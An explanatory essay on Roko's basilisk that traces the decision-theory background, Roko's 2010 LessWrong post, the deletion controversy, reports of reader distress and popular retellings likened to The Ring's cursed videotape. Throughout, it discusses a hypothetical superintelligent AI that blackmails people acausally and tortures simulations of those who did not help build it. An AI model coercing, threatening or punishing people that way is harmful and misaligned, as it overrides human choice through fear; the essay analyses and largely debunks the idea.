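# Roko's basilisk retold as the cursed videotape from The Ring

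## What Roko argued in 2010, and how the tape in The Ring works

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a superintelligent AI that might one day punish people who could have helped to create it but did too little. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum devoted to rationality and the future of AI. In a simpler form of the idea, the curse version, hearing about the AI is enough to mark a person for punishment. *The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time*, David Auerbach's 2014 article in Slate, compares this version to a horror film: "It's like the videotape in The Ring." In the film, anyone who watches the tape dies a week later.

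Roko's argument takes longer to explain than the tape's rules because it draws on an ongoing dispute in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Without that background, it is hard to see why anyone would worry about a threat from something that does not exist.

### Two boxes and two copies

Newcomb's problem is the usual introduction to the dispute. In Auerbach's telling, an alien sets out two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds either $1 million or nothing, and the player cannot see which. The player may take both boxes or only B. A week earlier, the alien's supercomputer, which has never been wrong, predicted the player's choice. The alien put the million in B if the prediction was "only B" and left it empty if the prediction was "both".

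Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the best physical effects. By the time the player chooses, the million is either in the box or not, and the choice can't change that. Taking both boxes therefore brings in $1,000 more in either case, so a causal decision theorist takes both. This is awkward for the theory because players who reason this way go home with $1,000, while players who take only B go home with a million.

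Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, proposed timeless decision theory as an alternative. An agent who follows it also considers other agents' choices that correlate with its own because those agents reason the same way. To predict the player reliably, the supercomputer has to run something very like the player's own deliberation. That deliberation produces the same result in last week's prediction and in the player's head today. The player should therefore settle on the result that goes best in both places, which is to take only B.

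Taking one box can be the better choice even if the predictor is far from perfect. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, and its accuracy comes from modelling the player's reasoning. Then taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *p* on average, and taking two is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*). One box is worth more when *p* exceeds 0.5005.

LessWrong's wiki article on the affair makes the same point with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. If the second player is an exact copy of the first, a causal decision theorist still treats the copy's move as fixed. Defecting then pays her $15 instead of $10 if the copy cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if it defects. So she defects, her copy does the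 same, and each gets $1. But two identical reasoners cannot make different moves, so the only possible outcomes were $10 each and $1 each. An agent who takes this correlation into account cooperates, because $10 is the better of the two.

Both puzzles are Newcomb-like problems, in which the outcome of a choice depends on someone else's accurate prediction or model of the chooser. Philosophers have not settled them. Causal decision theory is still the most popular view among working decision theorists, as LessWrong concedes. Its rival, timeless decision theory, was unfinished in 2010. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile but detailed account of the affair, points out that Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on the theory put off the formal statement until later. Even on its own terms, the theory leads to cooperation only if both players follow it and each knows that the other does.

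### Alice and Bob

Roko saw that the reasoning that lets two copies cooperate also seems to let one agent threaten another across time. According to RationalWiki, another LessWrong contributor, Stuart Armstrong, had already written about "acausal blackmail" as a consequence of timeless decision theory in March 2010, after a workshop talk by Yudkowsky. Acausal blackmail is a threat that works only because the target can model the threatener, without any message or physical influence passing between them.

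LessWrong illustrates it with two characters, Alice and Bob. Bob is a program that nobody has run yet, and Alice has his complete source code. The code makes Bob do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. If Alice reads this and is certain that Bob will exist one day, she knows what each of her options will bring her. She then has a reason to pay, even though Bob has not communicated with her and could not have done so.

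Alice either pays or doesn't, and Bob later reacts as any creditor might, which is ordinary cause and effect. The odd part is that Bob's later conduct also influences whether Alice pays, and it does so only through what she knows. If she had never read the code, Bob might still hurt her later, but he could not have moved her to pay.

The threat works only if Bob would really carry it out. Suppose he follows causal decision theory. By the time he is running, Alice has either paid or not, and hurting her would use up resources without changing that. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money and there is no blackmail.

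A Bob who follows timeless decision theory reasons differently. (So does one who follows updateless decision theory, a later proposal by the cryptographer Wei Dai, in which an agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act.) Insofar as Alice models him accurately, she has a copy of him in her head, so his decision to punish or relent and her forecast of it come from the same code, like the moves of the two copies in the dilemma. If Bob is the kind of program that relents, Alice will have foreseen this and given nothing, so he appears to have a reason to be the kind that follows through. The effect resembles precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act one would have no reason to carry out later. But Bob cannot bind himself before Alice decides, so he has to be the program she predicted when he finally runs.

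LessWrong's users mostly rejected the step from cooperation to blackmail, mainly because an AI that already exists gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Still, the example shows that Roko's argument required an earlier party who knows the later one in great detail, a later party whose decision theory makes the threat credible, and near-certainty that the later party will exist.

### The post of 23 July 2010

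Roko's Bob was an AI that its makers would have regarded as a success. Yudkowsky's research organisation, then called the Singularity Institute and now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hoped to make sure that the first superintelligent AI would be safe. Yudkowsky's early proposal was that such an AI should pursue coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better. He had already described the proposal as obsolete, but RationalWiki recounts that people still discussed it as a plan in 2010.

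The day before, Roko had written about a problem for the institute's supporters. If the institute's work mattered more than anything else, a good altruist ought to give it everything, but some donors had partners who threatened to leave them over the money. He posted the sequel, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", on 23 July, and the punishing AI was only one part of it.

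Roko's argument runs roughly as follows. More than 150,000 people die every day, and a benevolent superintelligence could save some of them. An AI that wants what humanity would want on reflection therefore wants to exist as early as possible, and money speeds that up. If the AI also reasons acausally, as Bob does, it can raise money before it exists by being the sort of AI that punishes people who held back, because donors who foresee this will give more. Roko therefore called it an "ominous possibility" that a good outcome would bring with it an AI that had precommitted to punishment. He described the punishment as "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

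In the passage that LessWrong quotes, Roko identifies the people in danger as "all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than 100% of their disposable incomes to reducing those risks. An existential risk is a danger that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

In the longer extract on RationalWiki, Roko describes a different group of people who would be punished. He imagines a world of plenty for people who are ignoring the problem and a "living hell" for many of those working on it, "say, the least generous half". A fairly generous donor is safe under this description, whereas under the first a donor who keeps back a single dollar is liable. Someone who knows about the risks and shrugs them off also seems to escape here, though not under the first. Roko was evidently thinking aloud, and no reading makes it precise who would be punished. But under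 both descriptions, a person who has never heard of existential risk has nothing to fear, and the institute's own half-hearted supporters have the most to fear.

The second stage of the argument concerns people who know about it. If a donor takes the possibility of punishment into account and gives more to avoid it, Roko wrote, the AI is "even more likely to want to punish you". According to LessWrong, he thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered the argument, because they were more likely to be able to simulate its source code. As in the case of Alice and Bob, this kind of threat can influence only someone who is able to model the agent behind it, so an AI that punishes to create an incentive has most reason to target people who have modelled it. Reading Roko's post brought a person somewhat closer to Alice's position.

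That part of the original most resembles a curse, and it was there from the start. It was also conditional. As Roko's first sentence is worded, a reader who followed every step of the argument and then gave away all of their disposable income would escape punishment.

According to RationalWiki, the AI would simulate the people concerned to predict how they would behave, then punish them by making the simulations suffer for that behavior. This could reach someone who had died long before if, as Yudkowsky believed, an accurate copy of a person is that person.

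Roko also offered his readers a way out, the "trick" of his title. He relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. If someone buys a lottery ticket, a version of the buyer wins in some branch. If the buyer has firmly precommitted to donating all the winnings to AI research, that version donates them, and the buyer has kept their side of the bargain with the AI for the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

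### What Roko concluded

According to LessWrong, Roko concluded that nobody should ever build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian and optimises for humanity's extrapolated values, because such an AI would be bad by those same values. He was using timeless decision theory, one of Yudkowsky's ideas, to argue against another, CEV, rather than appealing for donations.

Roko argued that if people build this kind of AI, it will punish those who gave too little. He thought this punishment would be monstrous, and concluded that people should build something else. The argument is easy to get backwards. A frightened reader may assume that someone will build the AI, and conclude that he had better start giving. Both arguments start from the same conditional claim, so a summary that gives only that claim leaves out Roko's conclusion.

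An exchange in the comments under the post shows which of the two he meant. One commenter objected that threats of torture would never bring in money and were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates. Roko agreed, writing, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He then suggested, in words RationalWiki also preserves, that the institute replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives" on people who work to reduce existential risk.

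### The tape

The videotape comes from Kōji Suzuki's novel *Ring*, published in Japan in 1991. Hideo Nakata directed the 1998 Japanese film, and the first of several Hollywood remakes, *The Ring*, followed in 2002. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Ring* gives a full account of the 1998 film, which reveals the tape's rules gradually.

The story of the tape first appears as schoolgirl gossip. Masami tells her friend Tomoko about a boy on holiday who set a video recorder to tape an empty channel. A woman appeared on the screen and told him that he would die in one week. He switched off the television, the telephone rang, and the same voice said that he had seen it. He died a week later. Masami is trying to frighten her friend, but Tomoko has watched a strange video with three other people, and all four got a telephone call afterwards. Her week runs out that evening, and she dies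 before the scene ends.

Reiko Asakawa, a journalist, investigates the four deaths. Her former husband Ryūji watches the tape, and so does her young son Yōichi. She learns that the tape was made by Sadako, a murdered telepath whose killer threw her body down a well. Reiko recovers the body, the usual remedy in a ghost story, but this doesn't end the curse. Sadako climbs out of the well on Ryūji's television, then out of the television, and he dies of fright. After his death, Reiko works out that to save Yōichi she has to copy the tape and show it to someone else within a week of his watching it. The film ends with her on the way to her own father with the tape.

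The curse falls on anyone who watches the tape, whatever they know or believe about it and whatever they did beforehand. A child who wanders in front of the screen has the same seven days as an investigator. Hearing about the tape does not trigger the curse. In the opening scene, Masami knows the whole story but has no deadline, because she has only heard it. The trigger is therefore narrower than in the curse version of Roko's basilisk, where hearing is enough.

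A viewer escapes by showing the tape to someone else, who then has a week to do the same. If everyone shows it to exactly one newcomer, then after ten escapes eleven people have watched it and one of them is still due to die. The chain can end only with a death; otherwise, as in the film's line, "It goes on and on." Whatever one thinks of the physics behind it, Roko's lottery ticket did not require the buyer to expose anyone else to the threat.

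The film's one-week interval already appears in Suzuki's novel, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Basilisks*, an article on information that harms.

### How both came to be called basilisks

A basilisk was originally a legendary reptile that could kill with a glance. In science fiction, the word has come to mean information that harms the person who takes it in. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls Suzuki's tape "a murderous Basilisk in the form of a cursed videotape" without mentioning Roko. The idea is much older than this use of the word. The encyclopedia's survey of the theme includes an 1889 Ambrose Bierce story about a story that kills its readers, and the Monty Python sketch about a joke so funny that people die laughing.

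The modern sense of "basilisk" comes from "BLIT", a short story by the British writer David Langford that appeared in the magazine *Interzone* in 1988. LessWrong credits him with coining it. Langford's basilisks are computer-generated images that crash the human brain much as bad input crashes a program. A terrorist named Robbo uses a stencil to spray one of them, the Parrot, on walls. He wears goggles that break up his view so that he never sees it whole. Four of the policemen who arrest him look at the stencil and die. Later, alone in a cell, Robbo realizes he has glimpsed enough distorted fragments to put the picture together in his mind. He tries not to, but he fails and the image kills him.

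That ending is closer to Roko's argument than the videotape is, since Robbo dies from having thought about something in too much detail. A LessWrong user, jimrandomh, first noted the likeness to "BLIT" in a comment on the original post. Roko had not used the word "basilisk" in his title, and for some months people on the site called the post "the Forbidden Post". Another user, cousin_it, first wrote "Roko's basilisk" early in 2011, and RationalWiki dates the name's rise in Google searches to late 2012. Auerbach compared the argument to the videotape in 2014, three years after it was first named for something that kills at a glance.

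## The deleted post and the reports that it harmed readers

Yudkowsky replied to Roko in the comments, partly in capital letters. He quoted Roko's remark that someone at the Singularity Institute had worried about this kind of punishment "to the point of having terrible nightmares", then wrote, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He went on to announce that he was banning the post.

His reasons were that the post might give people nightmares and that it might give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail against readers who thought about them in enough detail. An idea can keep a reader awake even if it is nonsense, but it can expose the reader to punishment only if a particular AI exists one day and has a reason to act on what that reader once thought. Even many reports of lost sleep would not be evidence that such an AI will exist.

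### The comment of July 2010

Yudkowsky told Roko not to think "in sufficient detail" about superintelligences considering whether to blackmail him. He wrote that thinking about them in such detail was the only thing that could give them a motive to carry out the threat, which is the same logic as in the case of Alice and Bob.

Someone reading quickly could take this for the curse version, because the dangerous act is a thought that most people will never have unless somebody tells them about it. Yudkowsky encouraged this reading in a closing note for people who had no idea why he was shouting. He told them that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things", and that a person has to be really clever to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought". A newcomer could reasonably conclude that the site's founder believed the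 post had put its readers in danger.

But if detailed modelling is the only source of the motive, hearing a summary of the argument doesn't create one. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone foolish enough to try such modelling knew the necessary detail, and he wasn't sure he knew it himself. By the comment's reasoning, there may well have been nobody at risk in July 2010.

Yudkowsky also told worried readers that there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which people accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. A blackmailer who foresees that the target will ignore the threat has no reason to make it. Yudkowsky said he banned the post anyway because nobody had yet proved that ignoring the threat was enough, and he wanted people to keep away from the subject until someone had worked out timeless decision theory properly. The ban was a precaution, which is a more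 modest position than the capitals suggest, though only readers who already followed the decision theory were likely to notice.

### Five years of silence

According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the post and all the discussion under it were gone within four hours. Yudkowsky wrote in a second comment that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". His justification depends only on the readers' distress, although the word "hopefully" would not calm frightened people.

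The ban also covered later mentions, and moderators left pages full of "comment deleted" markers. Roko deleted everything he had written on the site and left. One user protested by threatening to email right-wing bloggers each time a moderator censored a post, hoping to provoke harmful regulation that would make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. Yudkowsky didn't yield, which was consistent with his advice about blackmail.

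One member who supported the ban explained that supporters could not give their reasons without describing the idea, so they were trying to convince people who had never seen it that it was dangerous. Another user replied that this could work only as an argument from authority. This user thought the idea was dangerous but admitted that it sounded silly, and expected the danger to pass within decades as decision theory improved. To outsiders, this was hard to tell apart from a warning about a curse, because people who claimed to know something terrible were asking everyone else not to look.

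Much of what the moderators removed argued against the basilisk. RationalWiki points out that this left readers who were already worried with fewer refutations. Meanwhile, people who had never heard of the argument became curious. In November 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and LessWrong members discussed the damage in a thread called *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. One called the publicity a foreseeable case of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. Another argued that Yudkowsky could hardly complain if people learned about the basilisk from RationalWiki, since he had censored the topic on his own site for years.

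LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015. Yudkowsky himself has called the removal of the post "a huge mistake".

### Yudkowsky's account of his motives

Yudkowsky explained on Reddit in 2014 that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko out of shock and indignation. Roko believed he had found an idea that would make future AIs torture people who thought of it, and he had promptly posted it publicly online. Yudkowsky considered this a rotten thing to do to readers, whether or not the idea worked, and compared it to what the villains do in Langford's "BLIT".

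By Yudkowsky's account, he never accepted Roko's scenario. He wrote that an AI built on coherent extrapolated volition would obviously not torture anyone for failing to help it. He worried that one of the many similar arguments might work, so he treated the post as a possible information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. Since nobody stood to gain from reading it, he saw no reason to take even a small chance.

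Yudkowsky was recalling his own motives after four years of mockery, so his account deserves some suspicion, but his 2010 comment supports it. In Roko's post, the benevolent AI is the one that punishes people, whereas the blackmailers in Yudkowsky's reply are unnamed "distant superintelligences". He suggests that the friendly AI should cancel out the effects of blackmail so that nobody has a motive to attempt it. He seems to have dropped Roko's scenario within hours and to have been arguing about a more general one, as he later claimed.

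In the comment, Yudkowsky never tells Roko that the original scenario is wrong, and he later admitted that this omission was an error. Readers in 2010 saw him shout, call the thought dangerous and delete the post, and had no way of knowing that he was worried about a different argument.

Yudkowsky's 2014 explanation did not fully end the secrecy. He described some of the obstacles to the blackmail but said there were others he would not discuss, in case his reasoning had a flaw that somebody could repair. This follows from his general rule about hazardous information, but it also left his reassurance incomplete.

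Three days after Slate compared Roko's basilisk to the videotape in July 2014, Yudkowsky compared it to the *Necronomicon*, H. P. Lovecraft's invented book of forbidden lore, in a comment on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Even if the whole idea were broadly correct, he wrote, a person would need "fairly detailed knowledge of Cthulhu before Cthulhu starts trying to eat your soul". Slate's comparison leaves out this need for detailed knowledge. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth had the equivalent knowledge of a blackmailing AI.

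### Nightmares, damage and breakdowns

The reports of harm to readers began with Roko's statement that one person at the Singularity Institute, who wished to remain anonymous, had suffered nightmares. This account is second-hand and concerns a single case. It also can't be evidence that the post harmed anyone, because the nightmares came before the post.

The person later described, through another LessWrong member, anxiety about timeless decision theory, acausal blackmail and the possibility of living in a simulation, "not 'the Basilisk' particularly". Some of the anxiety dated from a visiting fellowship at the institute in 2009–10, and some was earlier. The person said that none of it amounted to a nervous breakdown and that the worry had faded about a decade ago. The account is not ideal evidence because it is anonymous and relayed, but it is the closest thing there is to testimony from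 the original case.

With "at least some readers", Yudkowsky was claiming that the post itself had harmed more than one reader. As moderator he was well placed to receive complaints, but he gave no names, numbers or symptoms. If the post really disappeared within four hours, he can have known only about people's immediate reactions to it. RationalWiki reports that some commenters complained that merely reading Roko's words had made them more likely to be punished. If that is right, a few readers came up with something close to the curse version on the first day, before any journalist had written about it. Their complaints are evidence of what they feared, but not that the fear was correct.

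The sentence then took on a life of its own. Last Word on Nothing, a science blog, quotes it straight after reporting that otherwise credible people insist the threat is real. The blog leaves out Yudkowsky's next sentence, the one in which he hopes that the argument is false and says that the distress would be reason enough to remove it. Without that sentence, a remark about upset readers looks like testimony about a dangerous AI. (The blog goes on to call the basilisk "stupid", so it isn't trying to frighten anyone.)

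The reports of breakdowns have the weakest support. In 2012 Nitasha Tiku, writing about New York's futurists, passed on a rumour that one reader had suffered a nervous breakdown. Two years later Auerbach wrote in Slate that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. In his comment, Yudkowsky only repeated Roko's report of one person's nightmares and expressed a wish to prevent more. Someone may have mentioned breakdowns elsewhere in the deleted discussion, and one member who remembered the episode thought someone had probably said something similar. But nobody has produced the statement, and the person with the nightmares denies having had a breakdown.

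Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, wrote that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously", and he found it funny that outsiders were so sure who was affected when they knew no such people. This was one member's impression, and it allowed that some users did take the idea seriously. Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of the institute, said in 2013 that people were foolish not to. Some posters tried to work out how to erase the traces of their lives so that no future AI could reconstruct them.

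Gwern's remark also concerns belief, but a person can be anxious about an idea he thinks is silly. RationalWiki's editors wrote their article after LessWrong readers emailed to ask for help with the basilisk, and they report that some of these readers were in serious distress even though they were fairly sure the idea made no sense. The editors haven't published the emails or said how many there were. Still, they had no stake in defending Yudkowsky's ban, and they added a long section of advice for anxious readers, so I would be surprised if they had invented the distress.

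The only numbers come from a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong users, which included a question about whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, another 189 (11.8%) said yes, but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for the wider readership, and "any sort of anxiety" could mean anything from brief unease to a month of poor sleep. The results are good evidence that the basilisk bothered some readers, but not that it caused breakdowns. The survey did not cover whether anyone expected to be punished.

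Roko returned briefly in December 2010 and wrote, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas." He described them as tools for inflicting large amounts of potential harm on oneself and put the probability at something like 1 in 500, but he didn't explain where that number came from. He appears to have meant something worse than worry, since he was already worried. Another user pointed out that Roko seemed to have changed his mind after talking to Yudkowsky, so his regret did not independently confirm the danger.

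### Ziz LaSota's fear

A recent case involves Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of a cultlike group called the Zizians. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) links the group to six deaths and reports that LaSota will represent herself against federal gun charges. *Zizians* (Kay, 2026), a review of a book by Andy Ngo, counts eight deaths and presents Roko's basilisk as one of the ideas LaSota built the cult on.

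The New York Times reported in July 2025 that LaSota was preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she wrote that she eventually came to believe "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world.

Unlike LaSota's hostile AIs, which punish someone for trying to stop them, Roko's AI is benevolent and punishes people who do too little to bring it about. Giving up would protect LaSota from the coalition but get her punished under Roko's first description.

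LaSota's fear also differs from the curse version, in which knowing about the AI is enough to bring on the punishment. In her version, a person could know all about the coalition and be left alone, as long as she didn't try to save the world. Her blog is first-hand evidence that ideas like this can terrify someone who takes them seriously. It is not evidence that any AI will carry out the threat, and the quoted passage does not connect the fear to the deaths.

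None of the three described being harmed by hearing the idea once. LaSota came to her belief over time, as her word "eventually" indicates, and the anonymous fellow's anxieties had grown out of a set of ideas about decision theory and simulation. Roko traced his regret back past the basilisk to the first link that had led him to read about transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits.

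## Slate's 2014 comparison, and the explainers and videos that warn their audience

The claim that merely hearing about the AI is dangerous spread mainly through outsiders writing about LessWrong. The first of them may not have known what the idea was. According to LessWrong's wiki article, an anonymous editor added a paragraph to RationalWiki's page on LessWrong a few months after the ban, about an idea so horrible that the forum had to censor it "for our sanity". The editor wrote, "Simply knowing about it makes it more likely of becoming true," and assured readers that LessWrong's members really believed this.

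The paragraph mentions neither an AI nor a punishment. A reader would have learned only that a forbidden idea existed and that knowing it somehow helped it come true. The editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's angry comments, and the wording keeps a little of Yudkowsky's reasoning, since he did think that a person's thoughts could give a blackmailer a motive. But he meant very detailed thoughts, which the editor reduced to "simply knowing".

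LessWrong's members could not easily correct this while the ban lasted, so RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for several years. Its editors expanded the paragraph into a separate article. They had trouble following Roko's reasoning and thought he was promoting Yudkowsky's AI programme. By 2021 RationalWiki described the targets more carefully, as people who knew how important the task was and did too little. It still said that "merely knowing about the Basilisk", for instance from reading the article, "opens you up to hypothetical punishment". On this wording, hearing about the AI makes a person eligible for punishment if they do too little.

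On 15 June, a month before Slate's article, a member of the link-sharing and discussion site MetaFilter posted about the affair under the title *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). The post repeats RationalWiki's account of distressed readers. It then warns anyone new to the basilisk that reading the post may have put them "in danger of eternal torture by a Friendly Artificial Intelligence", adding in parentheses that the victim would be "a perfect future simulation" of the reader. Most later warnings omit both the simulation and the AI's friendliness.

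MetaFilter's members did not seem frightened. One wrote that he didn't care what happened to a future copy of himself, because the copy would not be him. Others joked about welcoming their new AI overlords.

### The article of 17 July 2014

David Auerbach's Slate article also begins with a warning: "Reading this article may commit you to an eternity of suffering and torment." Auerbach then calls Roko's basilisk more threatening than three internet legends, Slender Man, Smile Dog and Goatse. Slender Man is a faceless figure in a suit who stalks children. Goatse is an obscene photograph that people tricked one another into opening. Smile Dog is the closest of the three to the tape in *The Ring*. It is a picture of a grinning dog that torments whoever looks at it, and the dog offers to leave its victims alone if they "spread the word".

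A few lines later, Auerbach describes the basilisk as an evil, godlike AI that will torture people forever if they see it or "even think about it too hard". "It's like the videotape in The Ring," he writes. His basilisk is worse than the tape, because the AI will resurrect anyone who dies and start the torture again.

Auerbach uses the tape only to illustrate how a person gets into trouble. He never mentions the seven days, the telephone call or the rule about copying. He also uses "Roko's Basilisk" as the name of the AI, whereas on LessWrong the basilisk was the argument. Nobody can see an AI that does not exist yet, so a Slate reader can set off the curse only by thinking about it "too hard". That phrase faintly echoes Yudkowsky's "in sufficient detail", which Auerbach quotes later in the article.

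In the middle of the article, Auerbach explains Newcomb's problem and adds a twist adapted from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. In this version, the alien opens box B before the player chooses and shows her that it is empty. Under timeless decision theory, as Auerbach presents it, she should still take only box B and go home with nothing, because she may be the simulated player inside the computer's prediction. If the simulated player turns down the $1,000 even after seeing that box B is empty, the computer predicts that the real player will take only box B, and the real player gets the million.

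He then gives the basilisk two boxes of its own. Box A holds a life spent helping to create the AI, and box B holds either nothing or eternal torment. The AI wants people to take both, so it puts the torment in box B for anyone who takes that box alone. A reader who might be inside the AI's simulation right now seems to have a reason to help. (RationalWiki traces the "you might be the simulation" step to a post that Stuart Armstrong wrote in February 2010, and notes that Roko did not use it.)

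Auerbach eventually takes back most of his opening warning. He writes that the basilisk is dangerous only to someone who believes all the preconditions and commits to the deal. If you reject the theories behind it, it "poses you no threat". He finds it ironic that the only people at risk, even of distress, are those who already accept Yudkowsky's ideas. In his last line, he pleads with "Almighty Eliezer" not to torture him. Readers who stop after the second paragraph get only the curse version and miss his explanation that it almost certainly doesn't apply to them.

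LessWrong's wiki quotes the article's passage about preconditions but leaves out the opening, and an abridged copy on Scribd lacks the sentence about the tape. A member of DakkaDakka, a forum for wargamers, reposted the whole article in case the others "didn't have enough to worry about". The first person to reply called it stupid, a textbook case of forgetting that a model is only a model. Another member pointed out that nobody has ever complained about getting $1,000 for opening a box.

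The comparison does not seem to have caught on. Searches under the film's English and Japanese titles found no other retelling that mentions the tape, though they could easily have missed a remark in a video or forum thread. Warnings to the reader are much more common.

### "Already too late"

In August 2014, Business Insider published an article by Dylan Love whose headline warned that just reading about the thought experiment could ruin your life. The Ghost in My Machine, a website of strange and scary stories, covered the basilisk in *Encyclopaedia Of The Impossible* (Lucia, 2017). The entry is written like a file on a captured monster, with headings for its "modus operandi" and "containment". It opens with a content warning that reading on may doom the reader to "an endless cycle of existential nightmares".

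Lucia's AI simulates every human being and tortures those who both entertained the idea that it might exist and made no effort to ensure that somebody created it. A few paragraphs later, Lucia drops the second condition and says the information dooms people "merely for thinking about it". Lucia also describes the idea as trying to spread itself as widely as possible, and suggests that the deletion of Roko's post may have been part of its plan. The only way to contain it is for every thinking creature to forget it, but nobody can warn others against it without bringing it up. Lucia advises readers not to talk or even think about the subject, then adds that if they're reading this, "it's already too late."

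This retelling most resembles *The Ring*, because the tape also survives by getting people to pass it on. Lucia lists Slate's article as a source but doesn't mention the film. Lucia's readers are worse off than the film's characters in one respect, because passing the idea on doesn't save them.

The device is older than the basilisk. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's survey of harmful information includes J. G. Ballard's "Now: Zero" (1959), a story that will supposedly kill its reader through a command hidden in the text. Ballard's readers presumably enjoyed the threat without believing it, and most warnings about the basilisk invite the same response. In *Roko's Basilisk and Technological Theology*, Cannon (2022) asks whether his readers have heard of the basilisk and answers for them, "Gulp. Too late." He adds a winking face, then presents an interview with an AI on the subject.

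The Last Word on Nothing makes a similar joke, but in its version the victim must also understand the argument. According to the blog, most people who look into the basilisk give up when they meet the phrase "timeless decision theory", which presumably keeps them safe. Anyone who perseveres and understands the argument faces "a lifetime of terrorised agony", at least "according to internet folklore".

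Some popular versions leave out the idea that learning about the AI is dangerous. In the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*, according to RationalWiki, the programmer Gilfoyle decides to work on an AI because he expects AIs to take power one day and punish anyone who "did not help them get there". That would include people who had never heard of the AI, so his version gives nobody a reason to avoid learning about it.

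### Podcasts and videos since 2022

A warning can also concern the audience's state of mind. The makers of the podcast Haunted Talks (2022) advise people who are struggling, or who don't want to deal with existential questions, to choose another episode. They tell everyone else to expect "a good chill". This advice is sensible whatever any future AI does, because there is decent evidence that the basilisk has upset some people.

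In September 2022 the science presenter Kyle Hill released a 13-minute video, The Facility's *How to Defeat Roko's Basilisk* (2022). Its description calls the basilisk a chilling threat "if you take it seriously", which makes the danger depend on belief, much as Auerbach did at the end of his article. A forum user who came across the idea in one of Hill's videos wrote a post titled *TIL about Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment*. The title goes on to say that some people consider it an idea that can harm you "by you simply knowing/understanding it". The Wikipedia summary below the title adds a second condition: the AI tortures people who knew of its potential existence and did not contribute to its development.

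Video makers have returned to the subject regularly. Isaac Arthur, who makes videos about the far future, released *Roko's Basilisk: Dangerous Knowledge & All-Powerful AI* on 4 July 2024. In the description he suggests that future dangers might "reach back into the past itself", but he does not tell viewers that they are now targets. Red Web released a 50-minute episode that September, *Could This Thought Experiment Harm You?*, which uses the basilisk to introduce the general idea of an information hazard. Its description reads, "What if simply knowing a piece of information could put you at risk?" Both titles use the idea that knowledge can be dangerous to draw viewers, though the second poses it as a question.

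James Felton's article for IFLScience, published on 21 March 2025, calls the basilisk a "banned" thought experiment "You Might Regret Reading About" and warns in a picture caption that knowing about it puts the reader at risk. Under the headline, Felton quotes Roko telling people who still want to know more after his warning that "you deserve what you get". The quote comes from a December 2010 comment in which Roko regretted ever having learned of these ideas. He meant to keep people away, but in Felton's article his words serve to attract readers.

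The bluntest statement of the curse is in *Roko's Basilisk: The Forbidden Thought Experiment*, a 30-minute episode of the YouTube series The Why Files released on 13 March 2026. According to its description, the AI will punish everyone who knew it was coming "but did nothing to help". The next sentence is "Now that you know, you're already in its crosshairs." This drops the condition of not helping, since viewers have had no time to help or refuse. The podcast version has the same description, but it is titled *The Murder Cult Started By A Banned Post* and puts more weight on the Zizians and the six deaths.

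Albert Burneko gives his readers no such warning in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (9 September 2026). In his summary, the AI punishes people who anticipated its arrival and either worked to prevent it or refused to take part. People who know about it would then be wise to help, to protect themselves "or their descendants" from punishment. As in *The Why Files*, knowing about the AI puts a person at risk, but Burneko keeps the condition that punishment depends on what the person does next.

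Burneko objects to the basilisk because he thinks it encourages fatalism. Two Anthropic engineers had written on Twitter that AI could kill everyone within about a decade, and he complains that people in the industry want the public to treat AI's arrival as inevitable. He thinks the basilisk works the same way because it "makes the future into the past." Once people regard the AI as certain, he argues, all they can do is work out how to placate it, and they never consider deciding together that nobody should build it.

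This is a fair complaint about the curse version, whose audience learns that they are in danger but not that anyone can choose whether to build the AI. It is less fair to Roko, who concluded that people should not build the AI.

### The Game and the Necronomicon

People have mostly compared the basilisk to things other than *The Ring*. One popular comparison is The Game, a joke game that everybody is playing. You lose whenever you think about it, and you must then announce that you have lost, which makes everyone within earshot lose too. RationalWiki quotes a tweet by Jay Rishel, who called the basilisk "a grown up version of The Game" and added that he had retweeted it so that all his friends would lose as well. The forum user who had seen Hill's video made the same comparison.

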